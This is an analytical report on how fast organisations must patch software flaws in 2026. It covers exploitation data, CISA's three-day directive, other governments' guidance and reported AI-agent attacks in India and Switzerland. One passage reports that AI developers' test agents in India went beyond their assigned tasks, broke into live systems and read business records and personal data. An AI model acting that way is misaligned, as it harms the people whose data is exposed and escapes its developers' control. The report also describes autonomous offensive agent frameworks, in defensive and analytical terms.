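Old flaws take up much of this effort, and attackers still use them. Verizon found attack activity over the previous 12 months for 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalog in February 2026. Attackers used nearly half of those 991 almost constantly, on 96% of days on average. Four-fifths of this group had CVE entries from before 2024. An organisation that patches new flaws within a day but never clears its backlog stays open to most of these constantly attacked flaws.

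### What AI has changed so far

Verizon said in its DBIR announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI was helping attackers cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. It gave no measurement there to support this, and it acknowledged that the data predate the latest AI models.

The DBIR contains a study of how attackers use AI, which Verizon carried out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic supplied data on 793 people or groups it had acted against for malicious hacking-related use between March 2025 and February 2026. It sorted their requests by technique, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Among the techniques for getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws.

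Most of the techniques were familiar. Verizon checked how many known malicious programs already used each one and found a median of 55. For fewer than 2.5% of the techniques, it found one program or none. Anthropic rated under 1% of the 793 as high or critical risk. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

The study includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its own models, and more skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection. It records what people asked for, but not whether an exploit worked, what it cost to make, or how many hours the AI saved. So it supports the claim that attackers want AI's help with exploits, but it can't confirm a drop from months to hours.

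Counts of published exploits aren't a good substitute for data on actual attacks. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025, and the number of flaws with an exploit in the same year rose by 16.5%. Much of the growth came from AI-written demonstration code, some of which didn't work or was misleading. Defenders may still have to spend time finding out which exploits are real.

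In 2026 AI models became much better at finding flaws. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April and warned that attackers could use AI-assisted discovery to hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. In May it reported more than 23,000 findings. Verizon wrote its discussion of AI and software flaws in February. Before publication, it added a note saying that April's results in flaw detection and exploit development had worried leading experts. It advised organisations to prepare for a large number of patches.

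In its report on the first half of the year, VulnCheck counted 126 Anthropic findings that had led to published CVE entries, and attackers had used one of them. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The number of new CVE entries rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. VulnCheck described AI's impact as "real but modest".

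Up to the middle of 2026, the clearest measured effect of the new models was on defenders' workload. Fast attacks may still be a problem. VulnCheck compared how often attackers used flaws found with and without AI, not how quickly an attacker with a 2026 model can turn a patch into a working exploit. The many flaws found with AI also lead to many patches that attackers can learn from. And the half-year VulnCheck studied ended well before the Swiss attacks of November.

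### Why attackers never use most flaws

In 2025, attackers used barely 1% of disclosed flaws, according to VulnCheck (2026). Its ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Many of the newly exploited flaws were years old, so the ratio is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The true share is somewhat higher because some attacks go unnoticed.

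Exploiting a flaw takes time and money. An attacker has to write an exploit that works reliably on other people's systems, find those systems, and keep the necessary servers running. This is worthwhile if many organisations use the software, anyone can reach it over the internet, and the attack gives real control. A flaw in an obscure accounting program that only a logged-in employee can trigger meets none of these conditions, and the attacker can usually find an easier way in. Verizon likewise attributes its data partly to the limited number of exploits that attackers can maintain at once, and warns that AI could remove this limit. If exploits come to require almost no time or money, attackers may start using flaws that previously weren't worth the effort.

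For now, an organisation doesn't know in advance which few flaws matter, and it can't rely on waiting for CISA's KEV catalog to list them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the vulnerable systems it runs to attract attackers. CISA had listed only 12 of them.

Verizon found that the longer a flaw has gone without an attack, the less likely a new one is. In a model based on about 1,000 flaws over six years, the chance of an attack in the next 30 days roughly halved once a flaw had gone 30 days without one, halved again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. After about a year, the chance was about the same as for a flaw that attackers had never used.

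### What a one-day deadline would add

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of exploited flaws that attackers first use within *t* days of the patch's release, including those they use before it. Suppose an organisation always patches exactly at its deadline. Moving from a 14-day deadline to a one-day deadline fully protects it from the flaws that attackers first use between day 1 and day 14, which are a share *F*(14) − *F*(1) of the total. If it already had a three-day deadline, the gain is only *F*(3) − *F*(1).

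In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, *F*(1) is roughly 23% and *F*(31) roughly 39%, if the date of CVE publication is used as the date of the patch. The difference is 75 of the 495 flaws, or 15%. *F*(14) can't be larger than *F*(31), so moving from 14 days to one would have fully protected an organisation from at most another 15% of exploited flaws. With the 2025 figures, the limit is 9%.

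VulnCheck doesn't say when in the month those 75 flaws fall. If they were spread evenly over its 30 days, about 33 would fall between day 1 and day 14, and 5 between day 1 and day 3. The real numbers are probably higher, because attackers have reason to hurry while most systems are still unpatched. The "even spread" columns below are therefore only illustrative, while the limits come directly from VulnCheck's counts.

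| Change in deadline | 2025, even spread | 2025, upper limit | First half of 2026, even spread | First half of 2026, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days to 1 | 4% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| 3 days to 1 | 0.6% | 9% | 1% | 15% |

The benefit of patching within one day depends heavily on how quickly an organisation patches now. An organisation that takes 43 days, Verizon's median for a complete fix, is open to attack for the whole first month. Cutting that to one day would gain it protection from at least 15% of the exploited flaws, while an organisation that already patches within 14 days could gain at most 15%. Much of the benefit of a strict deadline would therefore come from organisations that miss the older, looser ones.

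If attackers use 1.4% of published flaws, and a one-day deadline helps with at most 15% of those, the deadline helps with at most about 2 in every 1,000 published flaws. BACS limits its advice to critical updates on internet-facing systems, where attacks are far more likely, so the share there should be much higher. VulnCheck's figures cover all kinds of software, so they don't show how much higher.

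AI could increase or reduce the benefit of a one-day deadline. If it helps attackers start after five days instead of 30, they will exploit more flaws between day 1 and day 14, and a one-day deadline will prevent more attacks. If it helps them start within hours, even organisations that meet the deadline may be too late. This already happens with flaws that are not zero-days. According to StackHawk, Google found that attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed flaws within a day.

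No patching deadline can prevent the first attacks on a zero-day, because no patch exists yet, and these attacks cause much of the damage. Of the flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025, 56.4% first became known because attackers were already using them.

But *F*(*t*) counts a flaw as lost from the first attack anywhere, and most organisations aren't the first victim. An attacker with a zero-day often has good reason to use it sparingly, because each attack raises the risk that someone notices and the maker fixes the flaw. Once the patch is out, that reason disappears, and other attackers can learn about the flaw too.

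In 2025, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, before there was a patch. Three more groups began after Microsoft released patches in late July, Help Net Security reported. By patching within a day, an organisation that the first two groups had left alone could have kept the other three from using the flaw against it. A one-day deadline could therefore help even with a flaw like this, which is in the top row of VulnCheck's table, where such a deadline seems to achieve nothing.

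The calculation probably understates what fast patching prevents at a typical organisation, which only has to patch before an attack reaches its own systems. That may happen weeks after the first attack on someone else. Researchers rarely have data on this delay, and AI agents seem more likely to shorten it than any other part of the timeline.

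## The three-day rule in the United States and other governments' deadlines in 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cut the shortest standing deadline for US federal agencies from two weeks to three days. It replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 and binds the same civilian agencies. It also relaxed other deadlines, so agencies may now leave some flaws for 60 days and others until they next upgrade the system.

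CISA gave AI as a reason for the change, writing that attackers' use of it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. This is more cautious than Verizon's claim of a drop from months to hours, and closer to what the data from the first half of 2026 support. CISA also pointed to the growing number of flaws that people find with AI's help, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Most of the directive covers how agencies should prioritize patches when they have more to install and less time for each.

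### How an agency works out its deadline

An agency needs four answers about each flaw it finds on a system. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them as follows:

- Is the system publicly exposed? It is if people who haven't logged in, or whom the agency has no reason to trust, can reach it over a public network. The machine's physical location makes no difference.
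- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack? This covers finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. If attackers can't reliably automate all four steps, the answer is no.
- Does the attack give total or partial control? With total control, the attacker can make the vulnerable software do anything, or can read everything on the system. An attack with only a low chance of total control counts as partial.

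CERT/CC also reproduces all 16 combinations from CISA's table of deadlines, which fit into a smaller grid:

| Flaw | Neither exposed nor automatable | Exposed only | Automatable only | Exposed and automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV catalog, total control | 14 days | 3 days + break-in check | 3 days + break-in check | 3 days + break-in check |
| In KEV catalog, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
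| Not in KEV catalog, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 60 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV catalog, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days |

The three-day deadline applies when at least three of the four answers are the riskier ones. Even for a flaw in the KEV catalog that gives attackers total control, an agency has 14 days if the system isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. The three days include weekends, according to 陳's *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (2026), an article for the Taiwanese outlet iThome, so an agency that starts on a Friday has to finish by Monday.

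Listing in the KEV catalog affects the deadline more than any other factor. A flaw that meets only this criterion has a 14-day deadline, while one that meets only the exposure or automation criterion has 60 days. If total control is the only factor, there is no fixed deadline, and the agency can wait for the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. This weighting is consistent with the finding that attackers never use most flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reported that CISA also dropped the requirement to rank flaws by CVSS score.

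The biggest change may be for flaws with no known attacks. BOD 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix the worst of these on exposed systems. Agencies now have three days to fix an unlisted flaw on such a system if attackers can automate the attack and it gives them total control.

The flaw in the invented VPN gateway probably meets all these conditions. If the three days started when the maker released the patch on 21 April, an agency would have to install it by 24 April. That is 15 days sooner than under BOD 22-01, but a day after the criminal group's first attacks.

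Agencies can sometimes gain time by changing one of the answers. Inside Privacy reports that the deadline changes with the facts, for example when an agency takes a system off the internet. For the unlisted gateway flaw, this would extend the deadline from three days to 60. Once CISA had added the flaw to the KEV catalog, disconnecting the gateway would not extend the deadline, because a listed flaw that is automatable and gives total control has a three-day deadline even on an internal system. This is reasonable because an intruder who has got in some other way may be able to reach internal systems too.

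Under the table, two old flaws got different deadlines in August 2026. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, CISA gave agencies three days to patch CVE-2019-1068, a flaw in Microsoft's database software SQL Server, and two weeks to patch CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in the Linux component libuser. Both were in the KEV catalog, so neither could get more than 14 days.

The SQL Server flaw lets an attacker run code on the database server remotely. If the server is reachable from the internet, the flaw has two of the three riskier answers needed for the three-day deadline, and either total control or automation is enough for the third. An attacker can use the libuser flaw only if they already have access to the machine, so the attack is hard to automate from start to finish. The three-day deadline would then apply only if the system is exposed and the attack gives total control. On an internal machine, the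 agency has 14 days to fix the libuser flaw, regardless of what the attack can do there.

To find its deadline, an agency needs four answers. It has to work out for itself which systems are exposed, and CISA says it publishes the other three answers for every CVE number. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found that only 45.8% of CVE entries had the ratings for automation and impact. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells the missing ratings and so benefits from pointing out the gap. Most of the unrated flaws may also be old, because CISA's rating programme is only about two years old. Still, a missing rating can matter a lot, because if an unlisted flaw gives total control of an exposed system, the automation rating alone determines whether the agency has 14 days or three.

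### The check for a break-in

In three of the five three-day combinations, the agency also has to carry out "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken in. This applies when the flaw is in the KEV catalog, gives an attacker total control, and is either on an exposed system or automatable. Attackers are known to be using the flaws in the catalog, and a patch won't remove an attacker who is already inside.

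The announcement of the directive by CISA (2026) tells agencies to check whether an adversary compromised the system before they patched it. This could mean that the agency must finish the check before it patches, which would leave the flaw open for longer. CISA's implementation guidance points to a different order. Inside Privacy summarises the recommended steps, all timed from the flaw's listing in the KEV catalog:

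- Within 2 hours, the agency decides whether the flaw needs the fast procedure. If it does, it calls in the response team, which communicates over channels an intruder is unlikely to control.
- Between 2 and 24 hours, the team collects evidence and then installs the patch. It starts with data in the machine's memory, which disappears when the machine loses power.
- Between 6 and 24 hours, it begins to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder.
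- Between 24 and 48 hours, it analyses the evidence for unauthorised access, stolen data and ways back in.
- Between 48 and 72 hours, it writes a report and recommends what to do next.

The agency collects evidence before patching and analyses it afterwards, because installing a patch often requires a restart, which can wipe the traces an investigator needs. A full analysis can take days, and attackers could use the flaw throughout if patching had to wait for it.

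An agency that follows these steps installs the patch within 24 hours of the listing, two days before the binding deadline. So CISA was already recommending a one-day limit in June, but only as good practice for federal agencies and only for flaws it had already added to the catalog.

### From June to December

CISA gave agencies 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to apply the new deadlines in full. Agencies must also identify and label every system that outsiders can reach, and confirm their list of internet addresses and domain names to CISA each quarter. Without such a list, an agency can't tell which of its systems are exposed, and CISA's scanners may miss a forgotten server.

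The directive doesn't bind contractors unless their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts for needed changes. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also urged private companies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt similar rules.

The federal deadlines affected cloud providers within a week. On 16 June, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would bring forward its own new rules on finding and fixing flaws. The rules will become mandatory on 7 December 2026, the same day as the federal deadlines, instead of 1 June 2027. The grace period will end on 7 March 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Until then, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan, but all agencies will be notified of the plan. After the grace period, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

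FedRAMP proposed these rules in August 2025, before the directive, and tested them with providers from February to May 2026. In June it sped up the transition because it concluded that CISA wouldn't accept a slow one, and that providers who kept to the old process of monthly scans couldn't give agencies the assurance they would need.

FedRAMP calls monthly scanning "insufficient", and a simple example supports that description. Suppose a cloud provider runs the invented gateway and scans its systems on the 20th of each month. If the patch comes out on 21 April and the provider relies on scans alone, it won't discover the problem until 20 May, 29 days later. A three-day deadline that started at release would have passed almost four weeks earlier.

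FedRAMP went further than CISA in one respect. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, so a flaw without a rating gets the shorter deadline. But providers may not need a full fix if they make the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. FedRAMP also permits exceptions to the KEV deadlines for valid technical reasons. It reminded providers that all the periods are maximums and that they should normally act much faster.

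### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Six weeks before the new rules took full effect, a short federal deadline applied to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. The flaws caused worldwide alarm on 20 October. gHale (2026) reported the next day, in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*, that they let an attacker run code without logging in and affected every PHP installation that answers web requests. Fixed versions were already available, and CISA told organisations to update immediately, although it had not yet seen any attacks.

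Attacks took longer to succeed than many people had feared. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of companies recorded thousands of failed attempts over a week, and that two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, claimed to have seen successful attacks but later withdrew those claims. Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday, 25 October. CISA added the flaws to the KEV catalog on Monday evening and ordered civilian agencies to patch by Thursday, 29 October.

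It isn't clear whether any attack had succeeded when CISA set the deadline. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that some had. Greig reported on the same day that nobody had confirmed a success and that CISA wouldn't describe what it had seen. A spokesperson pointed Greig to the catalog's rules, which count both attempted and successful attacks as "active exploitation". A flaw can therefore be listed before any attack on it succeeds, which makes a deadline that starts at listing somewhat more useful than one that starts after a successful attack.

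The length of the deadline still depended heavily on when the count started. Agencies had three days from the listing, but about eight days from the release of the fixed versions.

| Event | Date | Days after 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions available | 21 October | 0 |
| Three-day deadline, if it had started at release | 24 October | 3 |
| Experts have working exploits | 25 October | 4 |
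| CISA lists the flaws | 26 October | 5 |
| Actual federal deadline | 29 October | 8 |

An agency that patched on the last permitted day was exposed for about four days after working exploits appeared. A deadline of three days from release would have fallen a day before those exploits appeared. The new table can require agencies to patch flaws before CISA lists them, but only if the flaws are exposed, automatable and capable of giving total control. Otherwise agencies would have had a 14-day deadline until CISA listed the flaws.

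The first publicly known successful exploits of these flaws took about four days, even though many people had a strong motive to exploit them quickly and PHP's source code is public. This is also some evidence against the idea that attackers can now turn every patch into a working attack within hours. However, someone may have had a private exploit sooner, and other flaws may be much easier to exploit.

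Greig also cited figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet. In the six days after 21 October, website operators patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services. Roughly three-quarters remained unpatched, despite worldwide alarm and a free update. This is no better than Verizon's figure for flaws in the KEV catalog, 60% to 70% of which were still open after a week. But many of the PHP services are probably neglected sites without an administrator, and experts warned that millions run versions so old that their owners likely can't update them.

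Dozens of governments and companies took websites offline during the first week without waiting for a safe way to patch them. CISA recommended this for systems that their owners couldn't update at once, and said a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a site, might help for a while.

### Other governments and the 24-hour limit

India's national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, recommended a one-day limit six months before Switzerland did, in its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* of 25 May 2026. The blueprint advises organisations with a critical flaw on an externally exposed system to patch it, apply a mitigation or remove the exposure within one day. If attackers are already using the flaw and the system is internet-facing or especially valuable, the recommended limit is 12 hours "where feasible".

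CERT-In calls these periods "indicative" and encourages organisations to apply them according to risk. They are much shorter than the American ones, particularly for internal systems:

| Flaw and system | CERT-In's recommendation | BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, internet-facing | 12 hours where feasible | 3 or 14 days |
| Critical, internet-facing, no known attacks | 1 day | 3, 14 or 60 days |
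| Known attacks, internal | 1 day, unless other protections are in place and documented | 3 or 14 days |
| Critical, high-value internal system, no known attacks | 3 days | 60 days or next upgrade |

CISA offset its three-day deadline by relaxing others, much as Australia did in 2023. India's CERT-In shortened all its deadlines, and even high-severity flaws have a limit of five days. An organisation with a long backlog would struggle to follow the Indian list in full, and the list is less useful for deciding what can wait. However, CERT-In accepts mitigations as well as patches at most levels, which makes the shortest deadlines more realistic.

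Australia came close to a one-day rule in April but set no deadline. In its 9 April advice on the most advanced AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a "daily patching mentality" for all systems, especially those exposed to the internet, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security*. An organisation could follow this advice by checking for patches every morning and still take two days to install one.

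In July, the Australian Signals Directorate was more specific about the threat. Its *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* says that AI lets attackers find flaws and develop exploits within hours and attack many systems at once. It also warns that attackers can combine several less severe flaws to do serious damage. This is a problem for any rule that reserves its shortest deadline for individually critical flaws.

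Australia's government told its departments to concentrate on the basics. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that the Department of Home Affairs saw no need for them to have the most advanced AI models and referred them to the Essential Eight, the source of Australia's 48-hour limit. ASIC, the country's financial markets regulator, wrote to the firms it supervises that their boards should make sure someone tests systems and deals with weaknesses early, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASIC urges cyber resilience as frontier AI raises risk*.

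Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", a flood of updates as skilled people with AI tools uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the agency advised organisations to update automatically where they can and use "hot patching", which fixes software without a restart. Where they can't automate, it suggested ranking updates with a method such as SSVC, the approach behind CISA's table.

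The NCSC wanted patches for critical flaws under attack installed immediately, especially on internet-facing systems. Taken literally, "immediately" is faster than 24 hours, but it sets no deadline, and the advice depends on someone having noticed an attack. Whitehouse also told larger organisations to check that their suppliers were ready, Computer Weekly reported, since a company can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't passed on.

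Singapore also put internet-facing systems first. Its Cyber Security Agency's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* lists fixing critical and high-severity flaws in these systems among the measures to take immediately.

Most of this advice was based on what AI might soon do, but by October India had actual attacks to report. An entry of 15 October in CERT-In's *Advisories* described attacks by AI agents on Indian organisations, more than a month before BACS confirmed the Swiss ones. Some of the agents belonged to AI developers, who were testing their models on the internet. These agents went beyond their assigned tasks, got into live systems and read business records, including personal data. None of the affected organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of these cases because the developers reported them.

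In other cases, criminals used openly available agent software for profit. CERT-In found that this shortened the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. The agents exploited conventional weaknesses. In the developers' tests, they used login details that organisations had left in public code repositories and configuration files, and no patching deadline would have removed those details. When victims of the criminal campaign fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers returned within days and on a larger scale.

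## The attacks reported in Switzerland in November and December 2026

On 19 November 2026, five weeks after CERT-In described the attacks in India, a Swiss university announced that intruders had got into one of its servers. The next day it blamed AI agents. BACS doesn't name victims, so the public account of this breach is the most detailed of any such attack in Switzerland, but it lacks the detail that matters most for the 24-hour advice.

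### The breach in Lugano

The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano uses an online form system to collect some job applications, scholarship requests and survey answers. Between 9 and 17 November, intruders exploited a flaw in the system's software and gained access to the data, according to the university's statement in Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026). The server held people's answers and the documents they had attached.

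In an interview for Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), Alan Valnegri, the university's operations director, called the breach a new generation of attack. He said that AI agents constantly search the network for weaknesses and had found one in the university's software. The attack disrupted the form system, which alerted the staff. They secured the server, and the university informed the authorities and about 8,000 users.

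The attackers may not have taken data from all 8,000 people. The university contacted people whose data the attackers might have obtained, whereas Netzwoche, citing the public broadcaster SRF, reported that the attackers took the data of about 8,000 users. Valnegri worried most about identity theft, because someone with a person's application documents could pose as them to a bank, an insurer or a public authority.

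Valnegri and the university described the flaw without naming the software or saying whether its maker had released a patch. A patch might have been available for months, or there might have been none. The dates of the attack at least show which release dates would have made a one-day deadline useful:

| If the maker released a patch | What a deadline could have done |
|---|---|
| By 25 October | A 14-day deadline would have been enough to prevent the breach |
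| 26 October to 7 November | A one-day deadline would have prevented it, but a 14-day deadline might not have |
| 8 to 16 November | A one-day deadline might have cut the breach short |
| After 17 November, or never | No patching deadline would have helped |

The third row depends on what happened between the first and last day. The university's statement describes access between 9 and 17 November, but the interview article dates the theft to 9 and 17 November, which suggests two separate visits. If so, a patch installed on the 13th couldn't have recovered anything taken on the 9th, but it could have blocked the second visit unless the intruders had left themselves another way in.

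There may have been no patch release date to count from. If the university or a contractor wrote the form system, someone had to find and fix the flaw before anyone could install a patch. Valnegri said that the university continuously updates its monitoring systems, but that doesn't show how current the form software was.

Some of BACS's other recommendations suit this case poorly. A university can't restrict a public job application form to a list of known addresses, and blocking whole countries would shut out foreign applicants. Multi-factor authentication protects logins, so it probably wouldn't have stopped an attack through a flaw in the software. Moving completed applications off the exposed server would have limited the loss whether or not a patch existed.

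### BACS's notice of 24 November

Five days after the university's announcement, BACS confirmed that it had received its first reports of attacks that used AI agents. The victims were companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. BACS expected more attacks that were fast and successful.

In its notice, BACS gave weak passwords and known vulnerabilities only as examples of what such agents exploit in general. It did not link either one to a particular Swiss victim or say how many break-ins involved each. The examples make it plausible that some victims had failed to install an available patch, but they don't establish it.

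BACS also described the agents' role cautiously, writing in the German version, *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, that the attackers acted "mit Unterstützung eines KI-Agenten" (with the support of an AI agent). A person may have chosen the victims, approved individual steps or taken over after the agent got in. The wording covers both a criminal who gives an agent a list of addresses and leaves it to run unattended and one who asks it for help with a single command, although the two pose different problems.

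### The changing counts

BACS's director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures in an interview with SRF on 26 November. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reported five confirmed attacks, four of which led to break-ins. Three attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The other two attacks both succeeded. Their victims were presumably small and medium-sized companies, which had reported voluntarily. Schütz said there had been no major outages, and it was still unclear who was behind the attacks.

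The figure of four successful attacks out of five doesn't match the notice, in which every known attack had succeeded. SRF's report didn't explain the difference, as Constantin pointed out. Both statements could be true if BACS knew of four cases on Tuesday and heard about a failed attack by Thursday. BACS may also have reassessed a case.

By 2 December the total had reached ten institutions in four sectors, with three break-ins, according to Netzwoche. The number of attacks had doubled in six days, but the number of break-ins had apparently fallen, possibly because the December figure leaves out the small and medium-sized companies. Without them, the November total was three attacks and two break-ins, so both numbers would have risen. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and BACS may have changed its count for another reason.

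The next figure covered critical infrastructure explicitly. The newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* reported on the cases first, and on Monday, 7 December, Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) gave a total of twelve reports, with details from a BACS spokesperson:

| Target | Reports | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| Financial companies | 2 | 0 |
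| IT service provider | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institution | 1 | 1 |
| Postal sector (paid test) | 1 | 1 |
| No description | 1 | Unknown |
| Total | 12 | 4 or 5 |

The first four rows match the ten institutions of 2 December exactly. The educational institution is probably the university in Lugano, though BACS hasn't confirmed this. The descriptions cover eleven of the twelve reports. The remaining report could concern another victim, a victim already described, or a case that BACS didn't want to describe.

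The postal case took place under a bug-bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outside researchers to find flaws in its systems. The researchers got in and were paid. The case is evidence that people using an AI agent could break into a system in that sector, but it wasn't a crime. Excluding it leaves ten known criminal attacks on critical infrastructure, three of which succeeded.

Neither the original 100% nor three in ten is a good estimate of how often such attacks work. A victim usually notices when intruders steal data or break something, whereas a failed attempt may leave only a few log entries that nobody reads. The legal duty to report also covers only serious attacks, so the first cases to reach BACS were probably successful ones. Meanwhile, BACS was giving operators of critical infrastructure technical indicators to help them recognise attacks by these tools. After the notice,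 some operators may have searched their logs and found failed attempts they would otherwise have missed. The recorded success rate could then fall even if neither the agents nor the defences had changed.

The six reports from cantonal authorities may not be independent either, because one attacker with one agent could have tried all six in an afternoon. If so, the five failures and one success are better evidence about the differences between those authorities than about attacks in general.

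The twelve reports of attacks that BACS attributes to agents are also a tiny part of what it receives. In a single week before mid-October, it received 1,587 voluntary reports of cyber incidents, the most since at least the start of 2025, according to Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026). Those came from companies and private individuals, so many were probably much less serious than a break-in at a cantonal authority. Schütz told SRF that attacks were becoming faster and more intense but that no "apocalypse" was coming, Netzwoche reported. BACS had seen no targeted attacks of this kind on individuals' online banking.

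### The reports about power, water and telecoms

Some accounts of the first cases were more alarming than the facts supported. The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) listed electricity, water and telecommunications providers as affected, citing SRF.

The German text points to a misunderstanding. Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026), which closely follows SRF's report, states that the attacks affected three operators of critical infrastructure. The next sentence begins "Dazu gehören beispielsweise" ("these include, for example") and lists power and water suppliers "or" telecoms providers. Grammatically, "these" could refer to the three victims, but a journalist who knew their sectors would have little reason to write "for example" and "or". The sentence makes much more sense as an explanation of what critical infrastructure is, and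 Constantin read it that way too.

BACS's later breakdown supports this reading. None of the eleven reports it described came from a power, water or telecoms company. If its counts are cumulative, the three operators from November should be among the ten institutions of 2 December. Those ten were public authorities, financial companies, an IT provider and an educational institution. The twelfth report, which BACS didn't describe, could have come from any sector, but it can't account for all three operators.

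The distinction matters for patching as well as public alarm, because a cantonal authority can usually patch its web server much sooner than a waterworks can patch its control system.

### What BACS means by agentic offensive frameworks

BACS called the software in the confirmed cases "agentic offensive frameworks". It said these agents search for vulnerabilities, select suitable attack tools and plan the next steps themselves.

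Such programs can spread quickly because people who download one for free don't need to train a model or write each attack tool. These users may still need skill to choose targets, hide their identities and make money from a break-in.

BACS wrote that the number of agents accessible over the internet, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October. It didn't give the two numbers or explain how it counted. The claim could mean that there are nearly twice as many different programs, or that a scan of the internet found nearly twice as many running copies. Inside IT described them as agents that cybercriminals can use over the internet, which fits either meaning.

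BACS took the increase as a sign that these tools were becoming more widespread, which fits a count of running copies somewhat better. Such a count would include copies that security testers run for legitimate work and miss copies that careful criminals hide. It would also cover less than two months, and the release of one popular program could produce most of the growth in such a short period.

BACS was counting freely accessible agents, not attacks. Inside IT placed the claim under a subheading about the number of attacks doubling, but the text beneath it gives only the figure for agents. The number of attacks could grow much faster than the number of agents, since one copy can attack many targets, or much more slowly if most people who install an agent only try it out.

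### The evidence that attackers used agents

Netzwoche reported that Valnegri's evidence for an AI agent in Lugano was system logs recording that the intruder had accessed all the files at the same time. A person clicking through folders couldn't do that, so the logs are good evidence of automation, but they are weak evidence of an AI agent because attackers have for decades used ordinary scripts that can also request thousands of files at once.

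The strength of a clue depends on how much more likely it is if an agent was at work than if a script was:

*R* = *P*(clue | agent) / *P*(clue | script)

If *R* is 1, the clue doesn't help to choose between them. Simultaneous downloads probably have an *R* close to 1. *R* would be much higher if the logs contained a failed request, then within two seconds a new one that worked around the specific error, and then 20 more adjustments of that kind. A script could do this only if its author had foreseen those errors, and a person would need longer. The university may have evidence like this from its forensic investigation, which was still under way when Valnegri spoke.

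Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an earlier case in Taiwan, which it treats as suspected. The security company Dream reportedly found that up to eight agents had worked simultaneously against what were apparently government systems, and had changed tactics when one route failed. Changing tactics in this way is closer to what distinguishes an agent from a script. Dream sells cybersecurity, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

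Records from the agent itself would be better evidence than the victim's logs. Investigators might seize the attacker's server and find the model's instructions and replies. The model's provider might find the attack in its own records, as happened in India, where AI developers told CERT-In about their agents' intrusions. The people responsible might also say what they used. The postal case could be the clearest of the Swiss ones because the researchers had permission and could describe their method openly.

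BACS called its cases confirmed, so it presumably has evidence beyond fast downloads. The technical indicators it shares with operators may include traces left by a particular framework. Recognising a framework would be fairly strong evidence, although this method would work best for public tools such as ARTEX and could easily miss a private one. BACS treats the reports as confidential and releases incident information only if this helps protect others or the victims agree. Outsiders therefore can't check how it reached its conclusion in any of the cases.

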